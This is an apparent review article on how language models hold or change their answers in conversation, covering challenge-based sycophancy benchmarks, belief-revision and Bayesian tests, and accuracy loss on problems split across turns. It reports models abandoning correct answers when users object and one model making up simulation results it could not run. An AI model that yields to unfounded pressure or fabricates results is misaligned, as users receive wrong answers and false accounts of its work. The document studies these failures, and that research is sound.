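$$\text{PWC} = \sum_{i=0}^{7} s_i\,\gamma^i$$

Here $s_0$ is 1 if the answer after the first challenge is right and 0 if it is wrong, $s_1$ is defined the same way for the second challenge, and so on. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1/2, so later answers count for less. The website for *Firm or Fickle?* uses $\gamma = 0.45$, which gives a maximum of about 1.82.

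| Answers after the eight challenges | Share right | PWC |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 100% | 1.82 |
| Wrong only after the eighth | 88% | 1.81 |
| Wrong only after the third | 88% | 1.61 |
| Right only after the first | 13% | 1.00 |
| Wrong only after the first | 88% | 0.82 |

With a discount factor below 1/2, each answer counts for more than all later answers combined. A model that gets the first answer wrong and the next seven right therefore scores lower than one that gets only the first right. That ranking makes sense if the user acts on the first reply, but not if the user reads to the end.

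Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, 85%, but averaged only 63% over the eight challenges. GPT-4o started at 78% and averaged 71%. It also had the best PWC, 1.69, compared with 1.51 for Claude and 1.25 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The averages appear to count a question as wrong throughout if the model's initial answer was wrong. If so, GPT-4o kept about 91% of its initially correct answers at a typical challenge, and Claude kept about 74%.

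Because the challenges only follow right answers, a model that ignores every user would get a perfect PWC. Li and colleagues raised GPT-4o's average from 71.3% to 74.8% by adding the model's confidence in its earlier answers to the conversation. To find out whether this also made GPT-4o slower to correct its mistakes, they would need to use the same challenges after wrong answers.

### Reasoning models under repeated challenge

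Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine reasoning models the same eight challenges in random order. The first three columns of numbers below come from their results. The last column shows how many dialogues would contain a wrong answer if errors were independent at the observed accuracy.

| Model | Questions right at first, of 700 | Accuracy over the eight challenges | Dialogues with a changed answer | Expected if errors were independent |
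|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 98.5% | 4.8% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 98.9% | 5.7% | 8% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 97.7% | 6.5% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 96.3% | 13.2% | 26% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 97.1% | 14.2% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 96.5% | 16.1% | 25% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 95.0% | 20.3% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 89.9% | 40.4% | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 86.3% | 52.3% | 69% |

Claude 4.5 answered correctly after 86% of challenges, but it abandoned a right answer at least once in more than half of its dialogues. Per-turn accuracy therefore greatly overstates how steady a user would find the model over eight challenges.

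For every model, fewer dialogues contained a changed answer than would be expected if errors were independent across turns, so the errors cluster. Some answers are probably less stable than others, and a model that has just switched to a wrong answer may take several turns to recover. The models usually recovered. Dialogues with a changed answer contained 1.5 to 2.8 wrong answers on average, depending on the model.

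Several models scored higher after the challenges than on the original questions, but the later scores cover only questions that the model got right at first. The comparison therefore can't show that models recovered from errors, although Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they did.

### What happens after many challenges?

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) challenged models whether or not their first answer was right. After each question, they repeated one of three messages nine times ("Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong"), then fitted a two-state Markov chain to the results.

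If $a$ is the after-correct error rate and $b$ is the chance that a wrong answer turns right, accuracy eventually settles at

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

Initial accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a model abandons 10% of its right answers at each challenge and corrects 5% of its wrong ones. If it starts at 92%, its accuracy is 47% after nine challenges and approaches 33% in the long run. A model that starts at 40% with the same two rates also approaches 33%.

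On a set of mathematics questions, predicted long-run accuracy was lower than first-turn accuracy by an average of 12 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 6.6 points for GPT-4.1-nano. The chain's forecasts were less reliable than these averages suggest. When Gemini was asked "Are you sure?", its accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but the chain predicted a long-run accuracy of 25.8%. That prediction assumes constant switching rates. If some answers are much firmer than others, accuracy will probably level off sooner, because the model changes the less firm answers first.

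To separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition, He and colleagues asked Gemini 500 of the questions nine more times without any challenge. Accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the challenges caused most of the loss.

Challenges can also raise accuracy. GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% on the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and gained about two points as the challenges continued. He et al. suggest that the model was switching between guesses, which can raise a score that starts low enough. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model found its mistakes.

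Better models also lose accuracy when challenged. In a version with step-by-step reasoning, He and colleagues combined "You are wrong" with a reworded question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on mathematics within six turns, while GPT-4o's fell from 89.5% to 84.1% on general knowledge. These figures cover different subjects, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to the model.

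### How much is an objection worth?

A user's objection can be evidence even without an argument. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time, and users object to 90% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they object to 72 of the 80 wrong ones and 92 of the 920 right ones. So 92 of the 164 answers they object to, or 56%, are right. The model should check its work, but keep its answer if it finds no mistake.

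In these experiments, the challenges didn't depend on whether the answer was wrong, so they gave the model no evidence of a mistake. The model can't know that, and if real users mostly object when they have noticed a mistake, some willingness to reconsider is reasonable. But the ninth "You are wrong" from the same user adds almost no evidence to the first, so it is hard to justify changing an answer after keeping it through eight challenges.

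### Drift without pressure

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers shift when nobody challenges them. Models answered 51 questions about political issues such as gun control and abortion. They then either read a long political text, of up to 80,000 words, or researched a topic online, before answering the same questions again.

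In separate experiments on moral dilemmas and safety, one model debated another or tried to persuade it. The table shows how often models changed their stated position.

| Model | Reading | Research | Debate | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | – | – |
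| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Only the reading and research columns measure change without pressure. Some of that change may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. The research figures roughly limit how much of each model's change could be random. If random variation caused all of Grok 4's changes after research, it would explain 10.8 of the 27.2 points after reading. Reading also moved models towards the politics of the text, which random variation wouldn't do.

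It is harder to decide whether these changes are unjustified, because a reader may have good reason to find some of a political book's arguments convincing. To test whether the arguments were responsible, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most relevant to each question. With 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases involving a small set of conservative texts. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. But a book with 200 sentences masked still contains plenty of argument, so a book on an unrelated subject would be a better control.

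Models' actions sometimes changed more than their stated positions. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices between actions that implied a political stance. A belief state based only on direct answers would miss most of that change.

The most striking number in the paper's summary, GPT-5's 54.7% shift rate, comes from debates. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues chose requests that one model accepted and the other refused. If GPT-5 agreed to help with a harmful request and then refused after Claude objected, that counts as a shift, though most people would call it an improvement. The rate shows that GPT-5 changes its position easily, but not how often it changed for the worse.

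### Logical rules for changing one's mind

The most influential theory of rational belief change is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Its main idea is that new information should change existing beliefs as little as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the model and its descendants still form the core of the field.

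*AGM-Bench* tests models against six rules from this theory. Suppose a model believes that a user's Lorenz simulation has $\rho = 28$, is chaotic and runs in Python, and then learns that $\rho$ is 10.

- *Success:* The model accepts that $\rho$ is 10.
- *Consistency:* It stops believing that $\rho$ is 28 and that the simulation is chaotic.
- *Inclusion:* It adds nothing except the new fact and what follows from it. For example, it doesn't assume that the user changed the time step too.
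- *Preservation:* It keeps unrelated beliefs, such as that the simulation runs in Python.
- *Vacuity:* If the news conflicts with nothing, for example that a run takes an hour, the model simply adds it.
- *Extensionality:* Wording doesn't matter, so "$\rho$ is 10" and "$\rho$ is half of 20" have the same effect.

Seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, answered 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. They usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but often broke the rules of inclusion and preservation. When the information changed repeatedly, they kept some claims that the user had withdrawn and dropped others that were still sound. The two reasoning models handled a single change better than standard chat models, but got worse faster as changes accumulated.

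A consistency score would miss many of these errors. If the model forgets that the simulation runs in Python, its remaining beliefs still agree with each other.

However, the AGM rules are a poor guide to how a model should respond to pressure from a user. *From Doyle to AGM (2026)* notes that the theory assumes full deference to new input. If a user says "You are wrong" and the model treats that claim as input, the rule of success requires the model to believe it. The model therefore needs another way to decide whether a claim deserves belief before it applies the rules.

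The original theory also gives little guidance on repeated changes. *Belief Revision: A Critique* explains that the theory determines what to believe after a change but not how to rank those beliefs for the next one. *AGM-Bench* therefore takes its rules for repeated revision from later work by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl.

### When the reason goes but the answer stays

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, measured how often models drop a conclusion they should keep. In one task, the model must choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose B has priority and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. If the user withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. If A had scored 10, the right choice would change to A.

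The table gives the average accuracy of ten open-weight models after the user withdrew a piece of evidence. The models either answered directly or wrote a brief explanation first.

| Task | Answer should stay, direct | Answer should stay, with reasoning | Answer should change, direct | Answer should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
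| Tracking events (bAbI) | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| Logic in everyday language (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Logic from facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The candidate task gives the clearest result because the models always chose correctly before the withdrawal. After it, they abandoned the right candidate more than half the time when answering directly. The two logic tasks are harder to interpret because initial accuracy was only 63% and 53%.

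If the candidate task had included only cases where the model should update, these models would have scored 93% and looked good at revision. *Belief Revision (2024)* avoids this problem by averaging accuracy on those cases with accuracy on cases where the model shouldn't update, so a model that never changes its answer can get at most 50%. In that paper's experiment too, models that were good at updating often did worse when no update was needed.

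Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, which raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points on cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning on similar examples helped much more, but mostly on the kind of task used in training.

### Checking the whole belief state

A fair test of revision needs an answer key that changes with the evidence. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) does this by adding or removing facts and rules at every turn of a logic problem. The BeliefTrack benchmark, introduced in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), goes further by checking every possibility the model has not ruled out.

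BeliefTrack has two environments. In Rule Discovery, the model has to work out a hidden rule from groups of three numbers, each labelled "yes" if it follows the rule and "no" if it doesn't. In Circuit Diagnosis, it has to find a fault in a circuit from instrument readings. After each turn, the model lists every rule or fault that still fits the evidence, and a program compares this list with the correct one.

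A short example has three possible rules: the numbers increase, their sum is over 10, or the largest is at most 5 more than the smallest.

| Turn | New message | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 8, 1): no | Increasing, small range |
| 2 | (2, 4, 9): yes | Increasing |
| 3 | (1, 5, 7): yes | Increasing |
| 4 | Correction: (3, 8, 1) is a yes | Sum over 10 |
| 5 | "I'm an expert, and I'm sure the numbers have to increase" | Sum over 10 |

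Xu and colleagues distinguish three errors. A model makes a *failed stay* if it changes its list at turn 3, where the evidence still leaves the same rule. It makes a *failed update* if it gets turn 4 wrong. That correction is difficult because the model has to bring back a rule it had already eliminated. It makes a *failed isolation* if the expert's claim at turn 5 leads it to give a wrong list when it would have given the right one without the claim.

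In a pilot test, Xu and colleagues gave three large models 135 Rule Discovery problems with irrelevant remarks mixed in. GPT-5.2 made errors in 20.0% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus in 46.7%. With 135 problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from about 14% to 28%. These totals don't separate the three kinds of error, so we can't tell from them whether the models were too stubborn or too easily swayed.

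### Training models to revise

Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller models. The reward was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one. Training included cases where the list should stay the same and cases where it should change, but no irrelevant remarks. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B on new problems.

| Environment and error | No training | Instructions only | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
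|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: failed stay | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Rules: failed update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Rules: failed isolation | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuits: failed stay | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Circuits: failed update | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Circuits: failed isolation | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

Training reduced both failed stays and failed updates, which a model could not achieve just by becoming more stubborn or more compliant. Training in one environment also helped in the other, so the model didn't just memorise particular rules or faults. Across both models and all the tests, failure rates fell by an average of 70.9%. Instructions that explained how to track the evidence had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B and sometimes made its performance worse.

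The failure rates can overstate how often a model fails in a single conversation, because the researchers ran each problem three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. A 60% failure rate would mean that about 26% of single runs failed if errors were independent from run to run, or 60% if all three runs always gave the same result. The failure rates also can't be compared directly with the pilot results for larger models.

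The untrained model sometimes ranked a correct rule first when asked to order all the candidates, but still left it out of its list. Some of its errors may therefore come from how it turns a ranking into an answer.

BeliefTrack is also simpler than an ordinary conversation because its rules define what counts as evidence. An expert's opinion is irrelevant when labelled examples determine the answer. But a model trained to ignore such opinions might also ignore ones that are usually relevant, such as a doctor's opinion about a patient. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

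### Changing by the right amount

Most evidence makes an answer somewhat more or less likely without settling the question. Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the change. It multiplies the probability of each possibility before the evidence by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The calculation about users' objections applied this rule.

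Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, compared seven open-weight models with this standard. In the simplest test, a model sees a series of coin flips and predicts the next one. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at first, the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $t$ flips should be

$$\frac{h+1}{t+2}$$

After three heads in four flips, it is 0.67. After 75 heads in 100 flips, it is 0.75.

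The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models overreact to evidence, but the wording of their prompt may partly explain the result. They asked the model to "Predict the next flip" and treated the probability that it would answer "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time. A model could therefore answer "heads" with near certainty while correctly estimating the bias at 75%. Asking for a percentage would avoid this ambiguity.

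In another test, models saw a person's film ratings, identified which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted a rating for a new film. Llama 3 70B was better than the 3B version at identifying the type but worse at predicting the rating. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the Bayesian answer) to 100 (no overlap), the larger model's distance was 45 for the type, compared with 61 for the smaller model, and 53 for the rating, compared with 28. A model can therefore revise one belief well but fail to apply the change to another that depends on it.

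When the models advised someone who was describing a personal conflict, they also gave a lower probability that this person was at fault than when they read the same facts without taking part in the conversation. Nobody had pressed them to agree, so this bias is closer to drift than to giving way to pressure. The larger models mostly corrected it as more facts emerged.

These models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, are old, and newer ones can do much better when they have time to reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify fictional proteins from experimental results and gave them all the necessary probabilities. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right protein was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian reasoner's. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner. In a harder version that has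 no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could reason but not run code, and came close to the ideal when it could run code.

Filbry and colleagues also found that conversation can make models more consistent. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, which have to obey simple rules. For example, the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. A model that puts them at 60% and 50% should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together pay exactly $1. Most sets of answers broke such rules when the researchers asked each question in a separate chat. When they asked the questions in one chat, the share of inconsistent sets fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, because the models could see their earlier answers and fit the new ones to them.

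In the protein test, the prompt repeated all the evidence before each update, so the models never had to recover it from a long conversation. Reasoning can bring a model close to the right update when the evidence is laid out clearly, but these results don't show how well it would do if a user mentioned the same evidence in passing over dozens of turns.

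## How do recent frontier models compare, alone and in conversation?

To test whether conversation makes a model less accurate, an experimenter has to pose the same problem twice, once in a single message and once spread over several turns. Otherwise the model may score lower in conversation only because the questions there are harder.

A word problem describes a boy called Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A user might instead ask when Jay will be ready for his snowball fight, then give the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that responds before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours.

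### Splitting a problem into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, built 600 such pairs from existing tests. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each problem ten times in each of three conditions:

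- *Full:* The model gets the original problem in one message.
- *List:* The model gets all the pieces in one message, as bullet points.
- *Split:* A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, reveals at most one piece per turn.

The list condition tests whether rewording the problem made it harder. The effect was small, as models kept an average of 95% of their score in the full condition. In the split condition they kept only 61%, which is the 39% drop the paper is known for. The table shows five of the models.

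| Model | Maths, full | Maths, split | Databases, full | Databases, split | Share of full score kept, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 64.3% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 70.7% | 93.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4% | 70.0% | 93.9% | 34.9% | 65.9% |
| o3 | 81.6% | 63.1% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 63.9% | 37.4% | 64.1% | 25.9% | 62.5% |

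Each conversation contains one problem, and the model gets credit for its best attempt at any turn, so these scores don't measure dialogue accuracy. In the ICLR version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that this scoring favours the split condition, because the model gets several attempts there and only one in the other conditions. The true drop in performance from splitting a problem with the same final answer is therefore probably larger than 39%.

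The loss also depends on the kind of task. Laban and colleagues tried a seventh task, translating a ten-sentence document that arrived two sentences at a time, and found no drop in either model they tested. A model can translate each pair of sentences as it arrives without revising what it has already written, but in the snowball problem one late fact changes the whole answer. Most dialogues in question-answering benchmarks are closer to the translation task, since each turn has its own question. A 39% loss on split problems therefore can't explain low dialogue accuracy on a benchmark such as ChaosBench-Logic.

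### Good runs and bad runs

Because every model attempted every problem ten times, Laban and colleagues could measure how much the result varied. For each problem, they defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

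Aptitude is a model's score on a good run, and unreliability is how far its score falls below that on a bad run. From the full to the split condition, average aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

On pass/fail tasks, aptitude and unreliability are less separate than they sound. With ten runs and the usual way of calculating percentiles, any problem that a model solves between two and eight times has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 97% to 60%, its aptitude can stay at 100 while its unreliability rises from near 0 to 100. These scores alone therefore don't show that models remain nearly as capable but become erratic.

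| How the model succeeds | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 97% chance on every problem | 100 | about 6 |
| 60% chance on every problem | almost 100 | about 96 |
| Always solves 60% of problems, never the rest | 60 | 0 |

In the second row, the model has become much less accurate on every problem, yet its aptitude is almost unchanged. The two measures do show that a model can solve most of the problems it fails in one split conversation when given them in another, so trying again is worthwhile.

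Setting the temperature to 0 did not make GPT-4o reliable in split conversations. Its unreliability on full problems fell from 17.8 to 2.8, but in split conversations it was still 29.7, even with the simulated user at temperature 0. Hosted models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Laban and colleagues also took 31 problems and split each into two to eight pieces. They conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference, because the damage appears as soon as there are two. That is true of aptitude, but GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight, so finer splitting did seem to make it less reliable. All 31 problems were complicated enough to yield eight pieces, and splitting a simpler problem in two might do less damage.

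### Have newer models improved?

The original experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) gave the paper reporting it one of ICLR 2026's two top awards. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, they mention concerns about its dated models but consider its conclusions still relevant.

*Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (The Decoder, February 2026) reports that when Laban's team reran its tests on newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, the accuracy loss in conversation shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the 33% as relative to the list condition, while the 39% is relative to the full condition. Measured against the list condition, the original loss was about 36%.

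In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran their own version on the four pass/fail tasks, with five attempts per problem. The last column shows the effect of their proposed repair, in which a second model rewrites the conversation as a single request.

| Model | Full | Split | Split, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
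| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The paper gives GPT-5.2's full score as 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91.1%. By either figure, GPT-5.2 lost almost half its score and ended up below GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model. DeepSeek also had a large loss despite its written reasoning, although it kept more of its score than the other two.

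A model's lead on single questions can also shrink in real conversations. In the medical threads that Munnangi and Savage collected, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o roughly halved between the first turn and the third.

Voice systems show the same weakness, with one partial exception. *SCB* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversation, tested four commercial systems, and all scored lower in the split condition than with the list. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.0% to 55.0%. GPT-4o Realtime fell only from 81.6% to 76.6%, and its split score was higher than its 70.0% on the original problems. The Gemini system scored highest of the four on the original problems, at 85.0%, so anyone choosing by scores on complete questions would have picked a system that did much worse in conversation.

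### Missing information or a misleading history?

Laban and colleagues blame the models, which they say attempt a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong attempts. Reasoning models did no better, perhaps because their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

Liu and colleagues dispute this. They argue that guessing early is a sensible response to a vague request, and that users who say what they want piece by piece leave out information that no model can recover. They therefore see the problem as one of communication between user and model, which neither larger models nor better training can fix.

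The argument works for the early turns but not for the last one. By then the simulated user has normally supplied all the essential information, and models do well when they get the same information as a list.

In an additional experiment by Laban and colleagues, the user ended a split conversation by restating all the pieces in one message, and the model tried again. On the four pass/fail tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it saw only the list of pieces in a fresh chat. The model therefore succeeded after the recap in about 43% of the conversations that had failed until then. A fresh chat would have solved at least 78% of those problems, even if they had included every failure in the list condition. The final message contained all the information in both cases, so the difference must come from the conversation before it.

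The results of the rewriting method fit both this explanation and Liu and colleagues' own. The second model passes on a clean request, and the assistant answers it without seeing the earlier conversation, which removes both the ambiguity and the assistant's wrong attempts. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues could have sent the rewritten request as the next message in the original conversation.

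Forgetting what the user said is unlikely to be the main cause of the models' errors. A memory system that looked up relevant facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, and models can usually restate the rules they break.

Their evidence that scale doesn't help is weaker. They cite a nearly constant loss of about 60% across models in the original data, but the models kept roughly 60% rather than losing it. The share kept also varied from 50.5% to 66.1%, averaging 55% for the three models with the lowest full scores and 64% for the three with the highest.

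Training can also improve performance in conversation a great deal. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to hold back while a request was incomplete, then trained them to give the same final answers they would have given to a complete request. Llama-3.1-8B's score in split conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. It still reached 70.1% when the model itself produced the examples of holding back, so it didn't need a stronger model to imitate.

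Under either explanation, a user whose conversation has gone wrong should ask the model to collect all the requirements in one message, then paste that message into a new chat.

### When the model looks things up

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Splitting a question can then cause the system to find the wrong documents or fail to combine the right ones. In September 2026, Handa and Azad tested this in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* with 750 questions, ten models and seven retrieval methods.

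Handa and Azad used questions that require several facts. One might concern a television series created by the voice actor of a certain cartoon character. In the split version, the user describes the series first and mentions the voice actor later. They scored answers by word overlap (F1) and again credited the best attempt in each conversation.

Average F1 fell 11.7%, from 43.6 to 38.5, when the system searched with all the user's messages so far. Over five attempts per question, aptitude (the 90th-percentile score) dropped by 1.9 points, while unreliability (the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles) rose from 13.4 to 19.7. The 10th-percentile score must therefore have fallen by about 8.2 points, more than four times as much as the 90th.

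Handa and Azad then divided the loss into two steps, from the full question to the list of pieces, and from the list to the split conversation.

| Retrieval method | Loss from rewording | Loss from splitting over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| RAPTOR | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| Dense (search by meaning) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
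| ToG-2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No retrieval | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Averaged over the seven retrieval methods, rewording the question lowered scores by 5.8 points, and splitting it across turns raised them by 0.6. So the new wording caused the entire average loss. Laban and colleagues found the opposite, with little loss from rewording. The results probably differ because search engines depend much more on exact wording than language models do. The three methods with the smallest rewording losses first use a model to pick out the names or keywords in the question.

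Each new message triggers another search, which may find documents that the first one missed, and gives the model another attempt. The negative numbers therefore don't mean that models combine facts better over several turns. When Handa and Azad compared cases where the system had found every necessary document in both conditions, the split conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, so models did have trouble putting the evidence together.

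The newest commercial model in the test, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, had the highest scores in both conditions but lost 5.4 points. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled. Judged only by its average score, it would have looked almost unaffected.

### Travel questions inside a dialogue

In all these experiments, the model could be misled by its own earlier replies. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) removed that possibility in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* by writing the earlier turns themselves. Their benchmark, BOULDER, has eight travel tasks, such as working out the price of a group's train tickets, finding restaurants open at a given time, and planning the shortest walk between sights. Eight models answered 100 questions per task.

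In the isolated version, the model gets the question and the data in one prompt. In the dialogue version, it acts as a travel assistant with search tools, and the same data appear as the results of earlier searches. Only the final answer is scored.

Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated questions. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored just over 0.70 because it often tried to write a program when it should have answered. Scores were significantly lower in the dialogues, even for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the instructions gave the time of sunset as 19:57, and the user wanted the last train that would arrive before then. In isolation, the model correctly chose the 17:59. In the dialogue, it incorrectly claimed that sunset was at 21:20 and chose the 19:59, which arrived after that, at 21:27.

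Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find the cause.

| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Add a few earlier turns to the isolated question | Lower |
| Merge the dialogue into one message | Higher |
| Add the travel assistant's role to the isolated question | Lower for about half of the models |
| Remove the tools from the dialogue | Often higher, but still below the isolated version |
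| Remove travel topics that the question doesn't need | Higher for some models, lower for others |
| Tell the model to take more time when it needs to reason | Higher for some models, but a large gap remains |

According to the study, the number of turns affects the loss most, while the role and the tools have smaller effects. The scripted history contained no mistakes by the model, so this loss is separate from any tendency of one error to cause the next.

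The models' style of answering may explain much of the drop in scores in dialogue. On isolated questions they wrote out long calculations, but in dialogue they replied briefly, often giving an answer first and justifying it afterwards. Some multiplied a ticket price by the discount instead of subtracting the discount, which gives £10 rather than £20 for a £30 ticket with a third off. Asking for at most two sentences lowered scores only a little further, because the replies were already short.

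It is unclear whether the gap would persist in models that reason privately before they reply. Kartáč and colleagues left out these models, which they consider too slow and expensive for this kind of service. Such a model could work out the ticket price privately and still answer in one sentence. Until someone tests such models, BOULDER's results apply only to models that have to reason in the reply itself.

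### One graded reply after a long conversation

Most tests of the newest models use a simpler design, in which the model reads a prepared conversation and writes only the last reply. These tests don't include the same question asked on its own, so they can't measure how much the conversation worsened the model's answers.

Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* is one of the most widely reported multi-turn benchmarks. It tests whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first turn, uses facts the user mentioned in passing, edits a document correctly through several versions, and stays consistent with its own earlier replies. A judge model answers one yes/no question about each final reply, such as whether any suggested dessert contains nuts.

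In April 2026, Muse Spark had the highest score on the leaderboard, 75.5%, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed at 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 69.2%. The margins overlap, and Scale AI ranks all three first. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without extended thinking and 37.2% with the maximum amount. Extra thinking rarely lowers a score by 19 points, so a fault in the test run seems at least as likely as a real weakness.

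The scores are low partly because Scale AI kept only conversations that at least three of six models from 2024 had failed. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails in 30% of ordinary conversations. *MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, describes a revision that introduced a new judge and changed about 54 of the tasks, so it isn't safe to compare these results with older ones. The published score also combines all four skills, so a model's consistency with its own replies could be much better or worse than its total.

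*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter score to longer conversations. It has 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch early on, and dozens of turns later asks for flowers for the home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a reply that recommends them fails whatever else it contains. In another, the user asks for a plan to quarantine a batch of medicine, but none of the agreed conditions for a quarantine has occurred, so the model has to hold off.

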